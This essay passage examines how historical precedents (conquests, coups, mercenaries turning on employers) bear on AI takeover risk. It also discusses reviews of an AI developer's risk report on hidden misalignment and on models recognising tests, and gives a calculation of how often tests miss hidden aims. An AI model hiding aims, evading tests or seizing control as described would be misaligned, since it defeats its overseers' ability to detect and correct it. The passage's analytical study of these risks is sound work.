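The essay calls this reasoning "self-sealing" because its defenders can keep any observation from counting against it. They can place superintelligence outside any sample of past cases, assume that enough intelligence overcomes any obstacle, and describe the future system so vaguely that it can differ in whatever way they need. According to the essay, this is why people who know the same facts give risk estimates ranging from about 1 per cent to 50 per cent.

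It also points out that scholars still disagree about what ended slavery and how much the internet added to economic output, even with full archives. If explaining the past is so hard, predicting an unprecedented technology from first principles should be harder still. This argument is weaker than it looks, because explaining what ended slavery requires working out what would have happened otherwise, whereas a forecaster only has to get the outcome right. Insurers, for example, predict the number of deaths next year quite well without being able to explain each one.

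Someone who appeals to intelligence in general without saying how much would be enough can fairly be accused of making a self-sealing argument. The charge is less fair when the argument is about self-improvement, because researchers can measure how much AI speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models of July 2026 had already crossed its early warning threshold for such risks, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Crossing that threshold isn't runaway self-improvement, but people who expected AI to differ from earlier technologies by improving itself made a prediction that could have failed, and the evidence for it has grown.

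One reply to the essay came from an account that describes itself as an autonomous AI agent and admits to having a stake in the matter. The account argued that if it is hard to show that AI belongs outside a reference class, it is equally hard to show that it belongs inside one with enslaved people. It concluded that we should be very uncertain, and that with so much at stake, this uncertainty is a reason for caution.

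Another reader argued that a known mechanism can outweigh a track record. Electricity, television and the internet didn't automate all intellectual work, but the reader didn't find that record persuasive because there is a much clearer way for AI to do it. The atomic bomb is a similar case. In 1945, Admiral William Leahy told President Truman, as an expert on explosives, that the bomb would never go off. He had experience with many bombs, but none that used nuclear fission. The physicists who expected it to work had fewer precedents but understood the mechanism.

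A mechanism outweighs the historical record only for the steps it covers. AI systems already do a good deal of intellectual work, so the evidence for that step is strong. The steps from there to lasting control over human affairs, such as getting people to obey or doing without them, are much less certain, and experience with human institutions is still relevant to those steps.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* criticises a similar leap in the other direction, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that AI is a "normal" technology, partly because its effects will arrive gradually. The paper's objection is that a change can be slow and still be unprecedented. This is fair, but slowness does matter to some claims about takeover, because a gradual change gives defenders time to respond even if nothing like it has ever happened. Both sides would do better to say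 in what respect AI is or isn't different and how that affects the outcome.

### Evidence from the models themselves

AI developers can also examine the system they are worried about. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) combines such direct evidence with precedent. It argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive and hidden misalignment, partly because earlier Anthropic models gave little sign of it. The report also draws on experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, on how the company trained the current models, and on tests of those models.

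Earlier models are a far closer precedent than any coup. But there are only a few of them, they share a developer and many methods, and each new model is more capable than any before it. The limitations listed in the report include that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that models might recognise tests more often than the company believes.

METR also published an outside assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.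 Their review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

How far tests should replace precedent depends on how often they would catch a problem. Suppose that experience with earlier models suggests a 10 per cent chance that a new one has a hidden aim. If tests catch a fraction d of such aims and never raise a false alarm, the chance that a model with a clean result still has one is

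0.1 × (1 − d) / [0.1 × (1 − d) + 0.9]

If an AI system has a 10 per cent chance of having hidden aims before testing, passing tests that catch 90 per cent of such aims lowers that chance to 1.1 per cent. If the tests catch only 30 per cent, the chance is still 7.2 per cent. Jurkovic and colleagues' doubts about detection are therefore also a reason to keep relying on precedent.

Direct evidence and precedent also answer different parts of the question. Laboratory tests can show whether a model tries to deceive people or seize resources, but not whether a government would hold together if a model tried this outside the laboratory. The record of coups and conquests is more informative about that. And if the risk is low mainly because the models are weak, that is reassuring only until a stronger model is built.

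### A checklist

Several of these standards overlap, and together they come down to seven questions for anyone who uses a precedent:

- **Claim:** Is it evidence about the attempt, its success, how long the result would last, or what would stop it?
- **Cause:** What produced the outcome in the past case?
- **Transfer:** What evidence is there that the same cause would operate with AI?
- **Differences:** Which known difference would be most likely to break the link?
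- **Search:** How did the author find the cases, and would a case with the opposite outcome have made the list?
- **Counting:** What is one trial, and are the cases independent of each other?
- **Alexander's question:** What evidence would change the conclusion?

A writer who uses an analogy only to show that something is possible can skip the questions about search and counting. Showing how likely it is requires answering every question. The last question also applies to someone who rejects a precedent because AI is different.

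### Auditing a catalogue of precedents

The 2026 essay *Precedents for the Unprecedented* offers an unusually large collection of precedents for testing these standards. It describes thirteen ways a superintelligence could go wrong and matches each with historical cases. Its author wrote it with extensive help from an AI. The stated aim is to show that worries about superintelligence follow patterns that have already caused serious harm.

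The section on takeover has 20 cases, counting each leader separately. They include the Norman conquest of England, the Manchu conquest of China, the East India Company, Bismarck, and Sam Altman's return as head of OpenAI five days after its board dismissed him. The stronger or better organised party got its way in all 20, at least for a time. Napoleon and Julius Caesar come closest to being failures, but both ruled before they fell. The essay includes the Bolsheviks' seizure of Petrograd in 1917 but not General Kornilov's march on the same city two months earlier, which collapsed when railway workers blocked his trains and his soldiers deserted.

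The essay seems to select its cases for their success, and some aren't independent, since Pizarro copied Cortés. It also tends to attribute the victories to the winners' skill and planning without addressing whether a rival with the same skills lost.

A section on hired soldiers is more interesting, because its cases ended in different ways:

| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| **The hired force took over and stayed in control** | Mamluks in Egypt, Anglo-Saxons in Britain, the Catalan Company in Athens |
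| **It dominated rulers for a long time, until one of them abolished it** | Rome's Praetorian Guard, the Ottoman Janissaries |
| **It rebelled and lost or backed down** | Carthage's mercenaries, Russia's Wagner Group |
| **Something else** | Polish soldiers in Haiti changed sides, Sudan's Rapid Support Forces started a civil war, and Microsoft came to dominate a market that IBM had hired it to help with |

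Here the author selected cases in which hired forces turned against their employer, whether or not they won. Three of the ten ended in a lasting takeover, which gives a very rough estimate of how often such betrayals succeed. The estimate is probably too high, because chroniclers remember the dramatic cases. The list can't show how often hired forces betray their employers, because it would look the same whether ten in 50 had done so (a 20 per cent risk for a ruler who hired one) or ten in 1,000 (a 1 per cent risk).

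The missing cases are easy to find. Swiss regiments served the kings of France for about three centuries, and hundreds of Swiss soldiers died defending the palace of Louis XVI in 1792. Gurkhas from Nepal have fought for Britain since 1815. A reader of the essay made the same complaint about its other sections, pointing out that most bodies keep most cancers in check, most companies serve their shareholders tolerably well, and few governments are controlled by their own guards. Someone who replied to the reader agreed that successful defences would have made the essay stronger.

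Some of the cases also need checking. The essay describes Soviet factories that met their quotas by weight with a few huge, useless nails, but another reader traced the story to a 1954 cartoon in the satirical magazine *Krokodil*. The essay also says that the Catalan Company carved its state in Athens out of Byzantine territory, but French nobles had ruled Athens for a century. The last of them, Walter of Brienne, had hired the Catalans and then refused to pay them, so the corrected history fits the essay's theme better than the essay's own version does.

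The essay achieves its stated aim reasonably well. It shows that powerful servants have turned on their masters in many different settings, and it is worth reading for anyone who thinks this can't happen. But almost every section begins by asserting that superintelligence poses "a significant risk of catastrophe", and a list of disasters can't show how large a risk is. Showing that would require either a complete set of cases or an argument that the defences that usually work would fail against AI.

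A researcher studying hired soldiers could first define a class, such as every foreign force that guarded a ruler's capital for at least ten years, and only then look up what happened to each ruler. Comparing the loyal forces with the disloyal ones might also show what kept them loyal. French kings hired the Swiss under agreements with their home cantons, which had their own reasons to maintain the arrangement, while the sultans of Egypt deliberately cut the Mamluks off from their families and homelands. If outside ties mattered across the whole class, the researcher could then ask whether anything could serve the same purpose for an AI.
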